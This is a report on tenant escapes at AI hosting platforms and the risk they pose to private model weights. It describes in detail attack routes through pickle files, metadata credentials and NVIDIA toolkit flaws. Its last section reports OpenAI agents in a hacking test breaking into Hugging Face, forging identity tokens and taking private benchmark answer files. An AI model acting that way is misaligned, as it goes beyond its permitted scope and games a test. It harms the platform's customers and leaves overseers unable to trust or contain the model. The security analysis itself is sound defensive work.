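# What tenant escapes on AI platforms imply for hosting sensitive and frontier model weights

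## Model weights, tenants and the boundaries between them

An AI platform stores, trains or runs AI models for many customers on the provider's machines. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of such platforms, notes that few organisations have the chips, data and engineers to do this work alone. Most therefore rent a share of someone else's equipment. A company that brings its own model to a platform leaves the model's weights there. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

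Providers put boundaries around each customer to prevent that. Since 2024 security researchers have crossed those boundaries on several platforms, and in July 2026 an intruder did too. These breaches matter when deciding whether to put private or proprietary weights on shared machines at all. The stakes are highest for frontier models, which are at or near the best capability available at the time and whose developers usually don't release the weights.

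### Why a server holds weights in the clear

Weights are stored as one or more files. OpenAI lists its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b at 116.83 billion parameters (here, the same thing as weights) in 60.8 GiB. That is a little over half a byte per parameter, because OpenAI compressed most of them to 4.25 bits each, and the model fits on a single accelerator, a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, with 80 GB of memory. The largest models of mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on protecting models while they run. A customer who has tuned somebody else's model may own only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts the larger model to one task.

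A platform can encrypt these files on disk and on the network, but it ordinarily has to decrypt them to run the model. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, consists largely of multiplying the input by the weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this requires full access to the weights' values. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the accelerator has to read the weights from memory again, as Noor, Rafee and colleagues describe in *LLMs in Cloud* (2026). The decrypted weights therefore stay in memory for as long as the model is serving requests.

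Computing on encrypted data is possible but slow, and the available methods mostly protect the customer's data rather than the model weights. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a system that took 366 seconds to put one 128-token input through a small model on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator, four and a half times faster than the earlier method they compared it with. The system hides the customer's prompt from the server, but the server still holds the weights in plaintext. On an ordinary server, anyone with full control of the machine can read the model. Confidential computing is a more practical way to prevent this. It uses hardware that encrypts memory in use and lets a remote party verify what software is running. In the design described in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the host machine can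 run the service without being able to read the model.

### Tenants and what keeps them apart

A tenant is one customer of a service that many customers share. Many platforms run their tenants' programs with Kubernetes, an open-source system that spreads work over a cluster, which is a group of machines called nodes. The control plane is the provider's software that schedules work on the nodes, manages every tenant and holds credentials, which are keys, tokens or passwords that let a program act with someone's permissions.

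Most of the tenants' programs run in containers. A container is a packaged program that has its own view of files and processes but shares the node's operating system kernel with other containers, so a flaw in that kernel or a careless setting can let a program escape. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and the processor and a supervising program called a hypervisor isolate it from the rest of the node. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* rates containers as a weaker boundary than virtual machines. For platforms whose tenants may run untrusted code, AWS's *Tenant Isolation* recommends strict network rules and an extra layer around the containers, such as a very small virtual machine.

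Other barriers do not depend on how the program runs. Network rules control which programs may talk to each other, but somebody has to write them, because by default every workload in a Kubernetes cluster can reach every other one over unencrypted connections. A credential's scope determines what its holder may read or change. The same guidance treats this scoping as the most important protection for the control plane, since a tenant who can edit other tenants' settings can switch off their other protections. A provider can also give a tenant its own nodes, cluster or cloud account, but sharing is common because it costs less.

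### The path of an uploaded model

Suppose a company uploads a private model and wants the platform to serve it.

The weights go into storage first. Hugging Face, which hosts models for the public and for paying customers, keeps them in a versioned repository that the owner can mark as private. Customers of Amazon's SageMaker service put them in S3, Amazon's general file store. One tenant's files may well share disks with other tenants' files. A permission check separates the tenants, with the storage service checking whether the credential behind each request covers the requested file.

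Weights need a program to run them, so the next item is a container image, the file from which a container starts. Hugging Face's dedicated service normally supplies a prebuilt image with a standard serving program, according to the company's *About Inference Endpoints*. SageMaker also accepts customers' own images. Some platforms build the image for the customer on machines that handle many customers' builds, so isolating the build machine matters as much as isolating the machine that later serves the model.

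Finished images go to a registry, a store from which nodes fetch them. Separation between tenants again depends on credential scope. Anyone with a token that can fetch every image in a shared registry can get other tenants' software, and any weights packed inside it, without any break-out. If the token also permits writing, they can replace those images.

The control plane then picks a node and starts the container. SageMaker sets up as many machines as the customer's configuration specifies and runs the container on them. Other platforms place several tenants' containers on one node, where only the container boundary, or a virtual machine around it, separates them. *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of the cloud security course Attacking Cloud Service Providers, describes the usual arrangement for managed training, in which the job runs in a project that belongs to the provider,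 separate from the customer's own, under a credential that the provider issued. This keeps the job away from the customer's other systems, but it also runs the customer's code in the provider's environment, with whatever permissions the provider attached.

AWS's *Custom Inference Code with Hosting Services* describes how the weights are then loaded. SageMaker copies them from S3 into a directory that the container can read but not alter, and the serving program moves them from there into memory. At least three copies now exist: one in storage, one on the node and one in the accelerator. Each is protected by a different barrier, and an attacker only has to get past the weakest one to steal the weights.

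In the last stage, the model answers requests. SageMaker passes each request to the container and returns the result. Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* describes three levels of access: open to the internet, open to holders of a valid token, or reachable only over a private link inside the cloud. These settings control who can query the model, but they don't restrict other code on the same node.

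### Uploading a model can mean running a program

Several common formats and services allow a model to include code that runs when the model is loaded. Opening such a model can therefore be riskier than opening a file of numbers, which is how people tend to think of models.

PyTorch, a leading toolkit for building models, saves weights by default in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects in memory. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file. If that function executes code, opening the file can run any code its author put there, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates with a harmless example. The company scans uploads for suspicious imports but warns that the scan is not foolproof. It also developed a replacement format called safetensors. A safetensors file contains a short header and raw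 numbers, so loading it cannot run code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*.

Even with a safe file format, some models need their own code to run. A model with an unusual architecture often ships with Python files that describe how to apply its weights, and the standard loading library will run those files if the user permits it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such code in only 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74 per cent). But a platform that serves those models has to run the code somewhere, and it runs with the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine.

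A customer who brings a whole container can run code on the platform without exploiting a flaw. AWS runs the customer's image and expects the program inside to run as root, the account with full rights within the container. Training jobs also run the customer's image, started in training mode. These platforms sell the ability to run code, so a stranger who does so has not yet broken into anything. The other tenants' security depends on how well the platform isolates that code.

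To reach the host machine, a customer who can only send text must first find a flaw that turns text into running code. Zhou and colleagues sort attackers on model services into six classes. These include the query-only user, who sends text and gets back text and sometimes probabilities, and the customisation user, who uploads examples for the provider to train on. Neither supplies a program. The class closest to a tenant with a malicious model is the supply-chain attacker, who controls a model file or the code that loads it and may aim to take over the host. Text-only customers can still steal proprietary weights through a model's answers, or infer a neighbour's prompts from the timing of a shared server, but the attacks of this kind in the review work through the service's normal outputs. On a hosting platform the exposed weights often belong to another tenant, whereas a company that sells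 text access to its own model risks losing its own weights.

### Four results of an escape

A tenant escape happens when one tenant gets out of its own environment and into the provider's systems or another tenant's. Security writers have several names for it. MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues attack methods, lists a technique called *Escape to Host*, while the cloud security company Wiz uses the term "isolation escape" in *Mitigate the risk of isolation escape with the PEACH framework*. Reports of actual escapes often use such names for four different results without distinguishing them, and whether anyone's weights were in danger depends on which result occurred.

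An attacker reaches the host by escaping the container onto the node, where they can access its processes and files. The severity depends on which other tenants share the node. If the provider reserved it for one tenant, the attacker finds mostly their own containers. But the node also holds its management software's credentials, and the Kubernetes guidance warns that a skilled attacker may be able to use these to move to other nodes.

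Reaching the control plane is usually worse. An attacker with broad rights there can start programs on other nodes, read stored credentials and rewrite the rules that separate tenants. That access exposes every customer in a shared cluster, including those who paid for dedicated nodes.

An attacker can read another tenant's data through either of these, but a storage or registry credential with too wide a scope is enough on its own. Incident reports can use "customer data" to mean prompts, training data, passwords or weights, so it also matters which of these the attacker could read. The model itself is at risk of theft only if the attacker can access the weights or a credential that opens them, and the attacker still has to get the file out.

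Attackers need write access to change another tenant's data. An attacker who can overwrite a model or its image can plant a hidden fault without copying the weights. Tampering can also lead to theft, because a replaced image will run alongside the victim's weights the next time the victim's service starts.

Some leaks fall outside the definition of a tenant escape. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examined the services that three model hubs provide for publishing small AI applications. Visitors to the same application could share containers, logs and leftover files. This is a real privacy problem, but the tenant is the application's owner, so the leaks did not cross a boundary between tenants. The paper also looked for failures of network isolation, exposed tokens and unsafe shared storage between applications, and found none on any of the three hubs. A boundary made of containers and Kubernetes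 rules can therefore pass a test, so the design alone is not enough to make the case against shared hosting.

### The argument against shared hosting

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors in AI models, notes that organisations are placing weights on third-party infrastructure and that a platform holding many companies' models is an appealing target. It adds that a company's own servers or private cloud are not automatically secure. A risk on shared machines therefore doesn't by itself show that moving the weights would reduce it.

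Set out in full, the inference from the published escapes to the danger for weights has six premises:

1. The boundaries between tenants on AI platforms fail repeatedly.
2. Real intruders cross them, as well as researchers.
3. The large cloud companies are not exempt.
4. An attacker who gains access to a machine or a credential can go on to take the weights.
5. The systems that serve frontier models are similar enough to the broken platforms to fail in the same way.
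6. The published cases are representative of platforms that nobody has tested, or whose failures nobody has published.

The conclusion is that keeping valuable weights on shared infrastructure carries a serious risk of losing them, but some owners can reach it without all six premises. If researchers have already broken into the platform that hosts a company's tuned model, the company can ignore how frontier models are served. It mostly needs to know whether the provider fixed the fault and whether the researchers' access extended to weights. A frontier developer that sells only text access has more to establish, because its customers may never be able to run a program on its machines.

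## What researchers reached on Hugging Face, Replicate, SAP AI Core and DigitalOcean

Most of the evidence that tenant boundaries fail repeatedly comes from one research team at Wiz, which sells cloud security products. The team opened customer accounts on AI platforms, ran code that the platforms allowed, and tried to break out of their own tenant environments. In 2024 it reported breaches of Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, where the software company SAP lets business customers train and run models. In 2025 it reported a breach of DigitalOcean's Paperspace and a second breach of Replicate.

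### Two ways into Hugging Face

Hugging Face's Inference API let people try out models from its hub without installing anything. For research published in April 2024, Wiz copied GPT-2, a freely available language model, altered its pickle file so that loading it would run Wiz's code, and uploaded it as a private model. When Wiz sent the model a question, the platform loaded the file, which gave Wiz a command line inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face ran models even when its own scanner had flagged them as dangerous, because so many of its users depended on the pickle format.

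The code ran in a container on a Kubernetes cluster in Amazon's cloud, where a machine can look up its own identity and credentials at a local address called the instance metadata service. Containers on Hugging Face's nodes could also reach that address, so the team could get a node's credential and exchange it for a Kubernetes token with the node's rights. The exchange required the cluster's name. After a few wrong guesses, the team used the same credential to find the name on a label attached to the nodes.

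The team used the token to list every pod in the cluster (a pod is one or more containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit). It then read the secrets (stored credentials) attached to its own pod and concluded that they were enough to move further through the cluster. Wiz mentions container escape techniques in its summary, but the route it describes used a credential and did not breach the container. Wiz calls the open metadata address a common misconfiguration or insecure default, and had already included the same technique in a public training exercise.

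The second route went through Spaces, where customers host small AI applications. A customer supplies a Dockerfile, a recipe for building a container image. The team first put its code in the part of the Dockerfile that runs when the application starts, but that environment was too restricted to be of much use. The team then moved the code to the part that runs while the platform builds the image, which it did on a different machine. That machine was connected to an internal registry that also held other customers' images, and the team could fetch or overwrite any of them.

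### Replicate's shared queue

Replicate asks customers to package their models as containers in its own format. For Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the team uploaded such a container and gained root rights inside it, but little else. The container's pod had no special privileges and no credential for the Kubernetes control software, so the team could not use the route that had worked at Hugging Face.

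The team noticed, however, that its container shared a network with a second container in the same pod, and that the second container had an open connection to a server running Redis, a data store that programs often use as a queue. The traffic was unencrypted, so the team could read it. The team did not have the server's password, but the second container had already logged in, and the team inserted its own commands into that connection.

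The queue held requests from many customers. Each entry contained the model's name, the prompt and an address to notify about the result. To avoid touching anyone else's data, the team picked a request from its own second account and changed the notification address to a server it controlled. That server received the prompt and then the model's output, which the team showed it could also alter. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have done the same to every Replicate customer.

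This queue carried prompts and outputs but not model weights. Wiz says an attacker could also have queried customers' private models, which might reveal something about how customers built them. That would concern the owner of a secret model, but it is much less serious than copying the weights.

Replicate deployed a full mitigation within 24 hours of the January 2024 report, according to the company's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, written by nickstenning. It encrypted its internal traffic and removed the network privileges that had let a customer's container interfere with its neighbour's connection.

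### Administrator rights at SAP

SAP had more safeguards. Its customers could run their own training code, but a checking program rejected the most dangerous settings, including any request to run as root. A network proxy beside each job blocked the job from the internal network. According to Wiz's *SAPwned*, the checking program failed to block two settings. One let the job look into the proxy's container and take an access token. The other let the job run under the proxy's user ID, which the network rules exempted from filtering.

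Once on the internal network, the team found several services that required no credentials. A logging service returned its own configuration, which included keys to stored logs from SAP's services and customers' jobs (SAP told Wiz that its own logs were not sensitive). Anyone who could reach the six file shares could also read and edit their contents, which were code and training datasets in folders labelled by customer ID.

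The most damaging find was Tiller, the server part of an older version of a tool that installs software on Kubernetes clusters. By default, it accepts commands from anyone who can connect to it. The team used it to read passwords for SAP's internal image registry and software store, which also allowed them to change the contents of both. They could also use Tiller to install a program with administrator rights over the whole cluster.

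According to Wiz, an attacker with those rights could have entered other customers' running containers and stolen models, datasets and code, or changed how a model behaved. The cluster also stored the keys that customers had given SAP so that their jobs could fetch data from elsewhere. The team was able to read its own account's keys for Amazon storage, an SAP database and an image registry in plaintext. An attacker could therefore have used SAP's cluster to steal weights that a company kept in its own cloud account, if the company had given SAP a key to them.

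Wiz reported its findings to SAP on 25 January 2024, and SAP fixed the first vulnerability and replaced the exposed secrets on 16 February. Twelve days later, Wiz reported that it had bypassed the patch with two new vulnerabilities. SAP deployed the last fixes on 15 May, 111 days after the first report, and Wiz published its findings on 17 July. So for most of that spring, anyone deciding whether to put a model on the service had no public warning that there was a known way into it.

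### A flaw the platforms had in common

Each of these breaches depended on how one company had set up its own systems, but the next came from software that most AI platforms use, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. The toolkit gives containers access to a machine's accelerators and comes pre-installed in many platforms and virtual machine images. Wiz had been investigating whether customers who share an accelerator could see each other's models through it, but dropped that question when it saw how much the toolkit does on the host machine while a container is starting.

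The flaw Wiz found, CVE-2024-0132, comes from a gap between checking file paths and using them. As a container starts, the toolkit makes certain library files available inside it, working from the host before the container's full restrictions apply. It checks all the file paths first, then attaches the files one at a time. Wiz later explained that whoever wrote the container image can arrange its files so that attaching the first one changes where the second path leads. The second path has already passed its check, and it now leads to the host's entire file system.

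That lets the attacker read all files on the node but not write to them. The attacker can still send commands through the channels that programs on the host use to communicate, including one that starts new containers. Starting a container with full privileges through that channel completes the takeover. The attack requires only control of the container image, which many AI platforms give every customer.

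NVIDIA released a patch on 26 September 2024, 25 days after Wiz reported the flaw. NVIDIA's security team later found that the patch was incomplete, as did Trend Micro (*Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*), and a further release closed the gap. The flaw also affected gVisor, Google's software that adds a layer between a container and the host's kernel. Wiz could still attach host files to a container inside gVisor, although on some systems it had to adjust the final step for taking control of the host.

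### The same escape on Replicate and DigitalOcean

The team tried the flaw on live services before the platforms knew about it. According to the abstract of the team's 2025 Black Hat talk, *Breaking Out of The AI Cage*, every major AI platform it tested was susceptible to the escape, but the escape was enough to prove access to other tenants' data only "in some cases". *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) compares three of the targets, Replicate, DigitalOcean and Microsoft's Azure. The impact was minor on one, the team's movements alerted the defenders on another, and the third ended in a complete takeover of the service.

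This research is the closest thing on record to a controlled experiment on tenant boundaries. The same team started in a customer's container on each platform and escaped through the same flaw. How much it could do next depended on what each provider had left reachable from the node.

On Replicate, Ben-Sasson and Riancho searched the node's running processes and found the password to a central Redis database, which was again the task queue. Replicate's earlier fix had encrypted the traffic and restricted customers' containers, but neither measure helped once the team could read files on the node. The queue still served many customers and one password still opened all of it, so, much as before, an attacker could have read and tampered with prompts and outputs for both public and private models. Replicate also seems to be the platform whose defenders noticed the intrusion.

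On DigitalOcean's Paperspace, the node's files included credentials for the Kubernetes cluster. The researchers used them to list the cluster's 727 nodes, and could also look up pods and read stored secrets. Their diagram of the attack shows a path from those credentials to models, source code and customers' secrets.

The same escape led to a queue of requests on Replicate and to a whole cluster on DigitalOcean, because the credentials within reach of each node granted different permissions. Two platforms are too few to measure how often an escape leads to either outcome, and these two differ in more than their credentials.

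### The second NVIDIA flaw and the 37 per cent figure

In May 2025 Wiz demonstrated another escape through the same toolkit, using a flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-23266. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* reports that Wiz earned $30,000 for it at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays researchers for working attacks.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a simpler mechanism than the first. During start-up, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with full privileges, and the helper inherited settings from the customer's container image. One standard Linux setting makes a program load an extra library before it does anything else. An attacker could use that setting to make the helper load a library from the image and run the attacker's code as root on the host. The build file for such an image is three lines long. NVIDIA published its fix on 15 July,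 59 days after the contest.

The contest entry shows that the attack works on a machine running the vulnerable software. It adds nothing to the earlier findings about live platforms, because the team did not have to get past any provider's other defences. The flaw became well known because The Hacker News (2025), citing Wiz, reported that it affected 37 per cent of cloud environments. Wiz had given a figure of over 35 per cent for the 2024 flaw.

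From an analysis of more than 100,000 public cloud environments, Wiz predicted that about 37 per cent of them could be vulnerable, according to SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw*. Presumably, an environment is one organisation's set-up in a public cloud, and it counts if any part of it contains a vulnerable version of the toolkit. The figure is useful for deciding how urgently to patch, but it is a poor guide to how many tenant boundaries an attacker could cross.

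Many companies that use accelerators in the cloud run only their own containers. If one of those containers escapes, it reaches a machine that belongs to the same company, not another tenant's. An outsider would first have to trick the company into running a hostile image. Such a company could still have the 2024 flaw if it had built a private cluster from Amazon's older machine images. According to Wiz's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), AWS had to issue new versions of the images it supplies for customers' Kubernetes clusters because the old ones included the vulnerable toolkit.

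Wiz's percentage counts environments that have the toolkit installed, but some of them may not use it. Wiz advises customers to check which machines actively use the toolkit before deciding what to patch first, and the 2024 flaw did not affect systems that connected containers to accelerators through a newer mechanism. The percentage may also understate the danger, because an AI platform with thousands of tenants counts as one environment, the same as a start-up with a single rented machine. A more informative number would cover only services that let strangers run their own images on shared nodes with the vulnerable toolkit and no second barrier. Wiz considers the danger most acute in shared services of this kind, but its percentage does not count them separately.

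### What lay behind the first boundary

The table lists the six routes on the four platforms. "Judged reachable" means Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' weights, but did not show that it had opened any itself.

| Platform and route | What the customer supplied | What gave way | What the team reached | Other customers' weights | Could an attacker alter anything? | Time to fix |
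|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, Inference API | A model in pickle format | Containers could obtain the node's credential | List of all pods; secrets of its own pod | Judged reachable | Not shown in Wiz's written account | Fixed by publication in April 2024; no dates given |
| Hugging Face, Spaces | A recipe for a container image | Build machine could reach a shared registry | Every image in that registry | Exposed if packed inside an image | Yes, any image | As above |
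| Replicate, January 2024 | A container | Network shared with a Replicate container | Queue of customers' requests | Not reached; private models open to queries | Yes, prompts and outputs | Within 24 hours |
| SAP AI Core | A training job | Network filter | Cluster administrator rights; files sorted by customer; stored cloud keys | Judged reachable | Yes, files, images and running jobs | 111 days, after one bypassed fix |
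| Replicate, CVE-2024-0132 | A container | The container itself, through NVIDIA's toolkit | The same queue | Not reached | Yes, by interfering with requests | No date given |
| DigitalOcean Paperspace, CVE-2024-0132 | A container | The container itself, through NVIDIA's toolkit | Credentials for a cluster of 727 nodes | Judged reachable | Implied by a complete takeover, but not shown | No date given |

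Each platform relied mainly on one barrier, and the systems behind it had little protection of their own. This was clearest at SAP, where Wiz concluded that the company had treated its internal network as trusted, and that better protection for the services on it could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. Hugging Face's registry had the same weakness, and Wiz recommended that the company require authentication even for internal registries.

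At Replicate and DigitalOcean, the systems behind the barrier did check credentials. But a machine that ran customers' code also held a powerful credential or, in the first Replicate breach, a tenant could tamper with a neighbouring program's logged-in connection. The effect was similar, because neither the queue nor the cluster could distinguish the provider's own software from a tenant using its credential or connection.

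According to Wiz, the metadata address at Hugging Face and the file shares and Tiller server at SAP were all open by default, and nobody had changed the settings. Wiz also partly blames Kubernetes, which connects the provider's control software to customers' programs through shared machines, identities and networks.

Like AWS, Wiz advises providers to reinforce containers with a stronger barrier such as a virtual machine. This addresses the NVIDIA flaws well but the three earlier platform breaches less well, because in those the team got out through a network connection or a credential and never had to break the container. If SAP had put each job in its own virtual machine but left the network unchanged, the file shares would have been just as open.

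The outer boundary failed on all four platforms, twice on Replicate, and in several unrelated ways, so the premise of repeated failure is well supported for that boundary. The two breaches through NVIDIA's toolkit were not independent, because the same flaw caused both. Some inner barriers held, including the environment in which Hugging Face ran finished Spaces applications and whatever kept the team from going beyond the queue at Replicate.

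### Whether anyone read the weights

Wiz's written accounts do not show the team opening or copying another customer's weights. Wiz wrote that its team "could gain" access to other customers' models at Hugging Face, and it described what an attacker with administrator rights could steal at SAP. Where possible, the demonstrations used the researchers' own property: a second account at Replicate, Wiz's stored keys at SAP, and a registry credential attached to Riancho's test container at DigitalOcean.

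The researchers made broader claims in person. "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts like models, data sets, code," Ben-Sasson said of Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP together in TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). Laliberte, who had attended the team's conference talk, discussed it with his podcast co-host Nachreiner in *BlackHat 2024 Day 1 Recap* (2024). His understanding was that the team had gained read and write access to all of Hugging Face's models, public and private.

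The two versions are compatible if "accessed" means having permissions that would have let the researchers open the files. Security researchers often use the word that way, and the written accounts don't show more than that. The clearest contact with other customers' files was at SAP, where the team listed the contents of the open file shares. Wiz says it saw code and training datasets there, and doesn't mention weights.

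A judgment that models were reachable is still a serious finding when it rests on administrator rights over the cluster where the models run. Researchers have good reason not to open a stranger's model, since doing so would itself be a breach, so the lack of copied weights is weak evidence that something would have prevented the copying. The team also did not test whether anyone would have noticed a very large file leaving the network.

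The platforms cooperated, and Wiz particularly praised the speed and openness of Replicate's response. DigitalOcean worked with the team on a fix, and SAP acknowledged the vulnerabilities on its website. Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit and had adopted Wiz's products to monitor its systems. It decided against banning pickle files and chose what it called a middle ground of scans, warnings and stronger isolation where models run. An intruder broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

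Wiz stated that no customer data was compromised at Replicate or SAP. That is hard to reconcile with Ben-Sasson's remark about millions of artifacts unless "compromised" means "obtained by malicious actors". An outside team also cannot easily know whether someone else had found the same route earlier. Replicate was more careful, reporting no evidence that anyone had exploited the vulnerability, but it could look for such evidence only in what its systems had recorded.

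## What an uninvited intruder reached at Hugging Face in July 2026

Wiz's work shows that researchers can get through tenant boundaries. The best evidence that others do too comes from Hugging Face, which has disclosed two uninvited intrusions.

The first incident came to light about two months after Wiz published its findings on the platform. Gülen (2024) reported in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* that the company had detected unauthorised access to Spaces and to the secrets that customers stored there. Secrets can leak through a tenant escape or a much simpler fault, so this incident alone adds little evidence about tenant escapes.

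The second case is far better documented. In July 2026 an intruder started with an uploaded dataset and went on to gain administrator rights over internal clusters. The intruder was a set of OpenAI models running as agents in a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose models they were. On 27 July it published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). OpenAI later issued its own technical report, which adds details missing from Hugging Face's account and contradicts it in places.

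According to the timeline summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. It worked partly from the agents' logs, which it retrieved from an outside machine they had used as a base. The agents spent roughly the last two and a half days of that period inside Hugging Face.

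### From a dataset to administrator rights

Hugging Face automatically reads uploaded datasets to show their contents to visitors. The programs that do this, called workers, ran in containers on a production Kubernetes cluster. A dataset can include a configuration file that specifies where the worker should find the data.

The intruder first wrote configurations that pointed at web addresses, including the cloud metadata address that Wiz had used in 2024. A list of permitted addresses blocked all of them. The intruder then pointed the worker at files on the worker's own disk, which the list did not cover. According to *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by the security company Delinea, the worker returned its own source code and its environment settings, which included cloud keys and a database password. Only after this did the intruder run code, through a second fault in how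 the worker handled templates inside a configuration. OpenAI counts 41 workers on which its agents eventually ran code.

The agents also used customers' credentials they had found exposed online, including 14 in a public dataset on Hugging Face. They therefore started with ordinary customers' rights and ended up in the provider's systems, which makes this a tenant escape.

The intruder could reach the metadata address directly from a worker. It obtained the node's credential and used it to log in to the cluster as that node. It then requested fresh tokens for a storage driver, a program that connects disks to containers, from the cluster's control software. The driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no rule stopped a new pod from taking full control of its host. The intruder created such a pod and became root on the node. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad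 Grants* (2026) points out that, after the initial entry, nearly every step used a credential or permission that Hugging Face's systems were set up to accept.

The intruder used those rights to read the cluster's stored secrets, including one object that held 136 keys. One key let it join the company's private network. Another belonged to a broker, an internal service that connects to many clusters. Hugging Face had given the broker one shared credential with full administrator rights on each cluster, and the intruder used it to become administrator of two clusters within one second.

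OpenAI says the intruder went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The times Delinea cites from Hugging Face's timeline support this. The intruder read the worker's cluster token at 10:10 UTC on 11 July and gained administrator rights through the broker at 22:43, 12 hours and 33 minutes later. The intruder spent most of that time on the first node, becoming root there at 19:53, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and then reached the broker's clusters in less than three hours.

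Delinea and OpenAI differ on how many clusters the intruder controlled. Delinea reads the timeline as showing that the intruder reached most of the clusters that accepted the shared credential. OpenAI describes administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a pod with full host access in another. Even by OpenAI's lower count, the intruder got well beyond the cluster where it started.

### What it could reach and what it took

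The most quoted fact about the incident is that the intruder accessed customer content in only five datasets. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this number covers the customer content Hugging Face identified and doesn't measure how far the intruder got. The table shows the affected customer content and the intruder's reach separately.

| System | What the intruder could do | What it took or changed |
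|---|---|---|
| Customers' datasets | Open private files with production credentials and forged tokens | Content from five datasets, apparently test questions and solutions |
| Customers' models | Not established | None reported |
| Internal database for the dataset service | Read it | Search-query records; no sign of bulk copying or of changes |
| Kubernetes clusters | Act as administrator on more than one | Copied secrets; started its own pods |
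| Private source code | Read and write a small set of repositories | Downloaded four; proposed a change that never shipped |
| Published images and packages | Try to alter them through the source code | No changes found |

The forged tokens matter most to owners of private files. The stolen secrets included the key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, which prove whom a program is acting for. With the key, the intruder could write valid tokens. Delinea reported that the intruder had used these tokens only to read its own private datasets. OpenAI's later report describes an agent using a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a collection of security tests. OpenAI's version is probably right, since it is more specific and the company could examine its own agents' records. The file may well be part of the five datasets,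 in which case the total is unchanged.

The accounts of the source code also appear to conflict. In noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI reports that an agent modified a private repository and opened a draft change, which set off an automated job before the draft was withdrawn. Dubach's narrower statement that no unauthorised change reached released software fits both accounts.

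### What this means for private weights

Hugging Face concluded that, apart from the five datasets, the intrusion affected no customer-facing models, datasets or Spaces. Its first disclosure had ruled out only tampering with public models, which left open whether the intruder had copied private ones. This later conclusion is broader, but it still depends on the intruder's actions that the company could recover.

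If no private models leaked, security controls may have protected them, or the intruder may not have wanted them. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's systems denied 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys. But those denials did not concern customers' models, and the intruder's goal explains the outcome well enough. It wanted answers to a security test, looked for datasets that might contain them, and took private files when it found them. It also seems to have avoided damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the intruder had issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

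A thief looking for weights would have searched for different files. Hugging Face keeps private models in repositories, as it does private datasets, so a forged token that opened one customer's private file might have opened another customer's private model. This is an inference. As trackr.live points out, a service can reject a correctly signed token on other grounds, and Hugging Face established only that the tokens worked on the services the intruder tried. A separate question is whether the broker's credential also covered the clusters that run models for the company's paid inference service.

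A 731 MB file is big enough to hold an adapter or a small model, but gpt-oss-120b is about 90 times larger. The incident is therefore better evidence about small private models than about frontier ones.

Leaked credentials exposed some owners without any escape. An agent confirmed that the accounts behind the 14 leaked credentials had write access to the platform. Anyone with one of these credentials could presumably have read or replaced private models in the corresponding account, and no improvement to the platform's containers would have prevented it.

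### How well one intrusion supports the premise

The agents were unusual intruders. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it applies to its public models and gave the agents far more computation than most attackers could buy. The agents were not trying to sell what they found. One could object that we can learn little about criminals or spies from an accident in a laboratory's test.

However, the weaknesses the agents used were ordinary. Delinea argues that a human attacker could have exploited the same excessive permissions, and none of the decisive weaknesses required the agents' speed. A motivated thief might have been slower but would have had more reason to go after the models. There is now one thoroughly documented case of real intruders crossing these boundaries, which is too few to show how often it happens.

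From early on 9 July, the same agents had root rights inside a customer's container on Modal, another shared computing platform, and used that container as the base for the whole campaign. But Modal says that its platform and its isolation between customers were not compromised. The agents had what they needed inside the container and may never have tried to leave it, so the lack of a reported breach is only weak evidence that Modal's isolation would have stopped them.

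### The same platform in 2024 and 2026

Wiz had entered through a model file, and the 2026 intruder entered through a dataset. In both cases, Hugging Face's software treated a customer's upload as data, although parts of it could act as instructions. After Wiz's report, the company strengthened the isolation for running models, but the dataset workers were a separate system.

Both Wiz in 2024 and the intruder in 2026 then used the metadata address to get the node's credential and enter the cluster. Hugging Face said in 2024 that it had resolved the issues, which may have been true of the clusters Wiz had used, but according to Delinea, the company blocked the address for all its workloads only after the 2026 intrusion.

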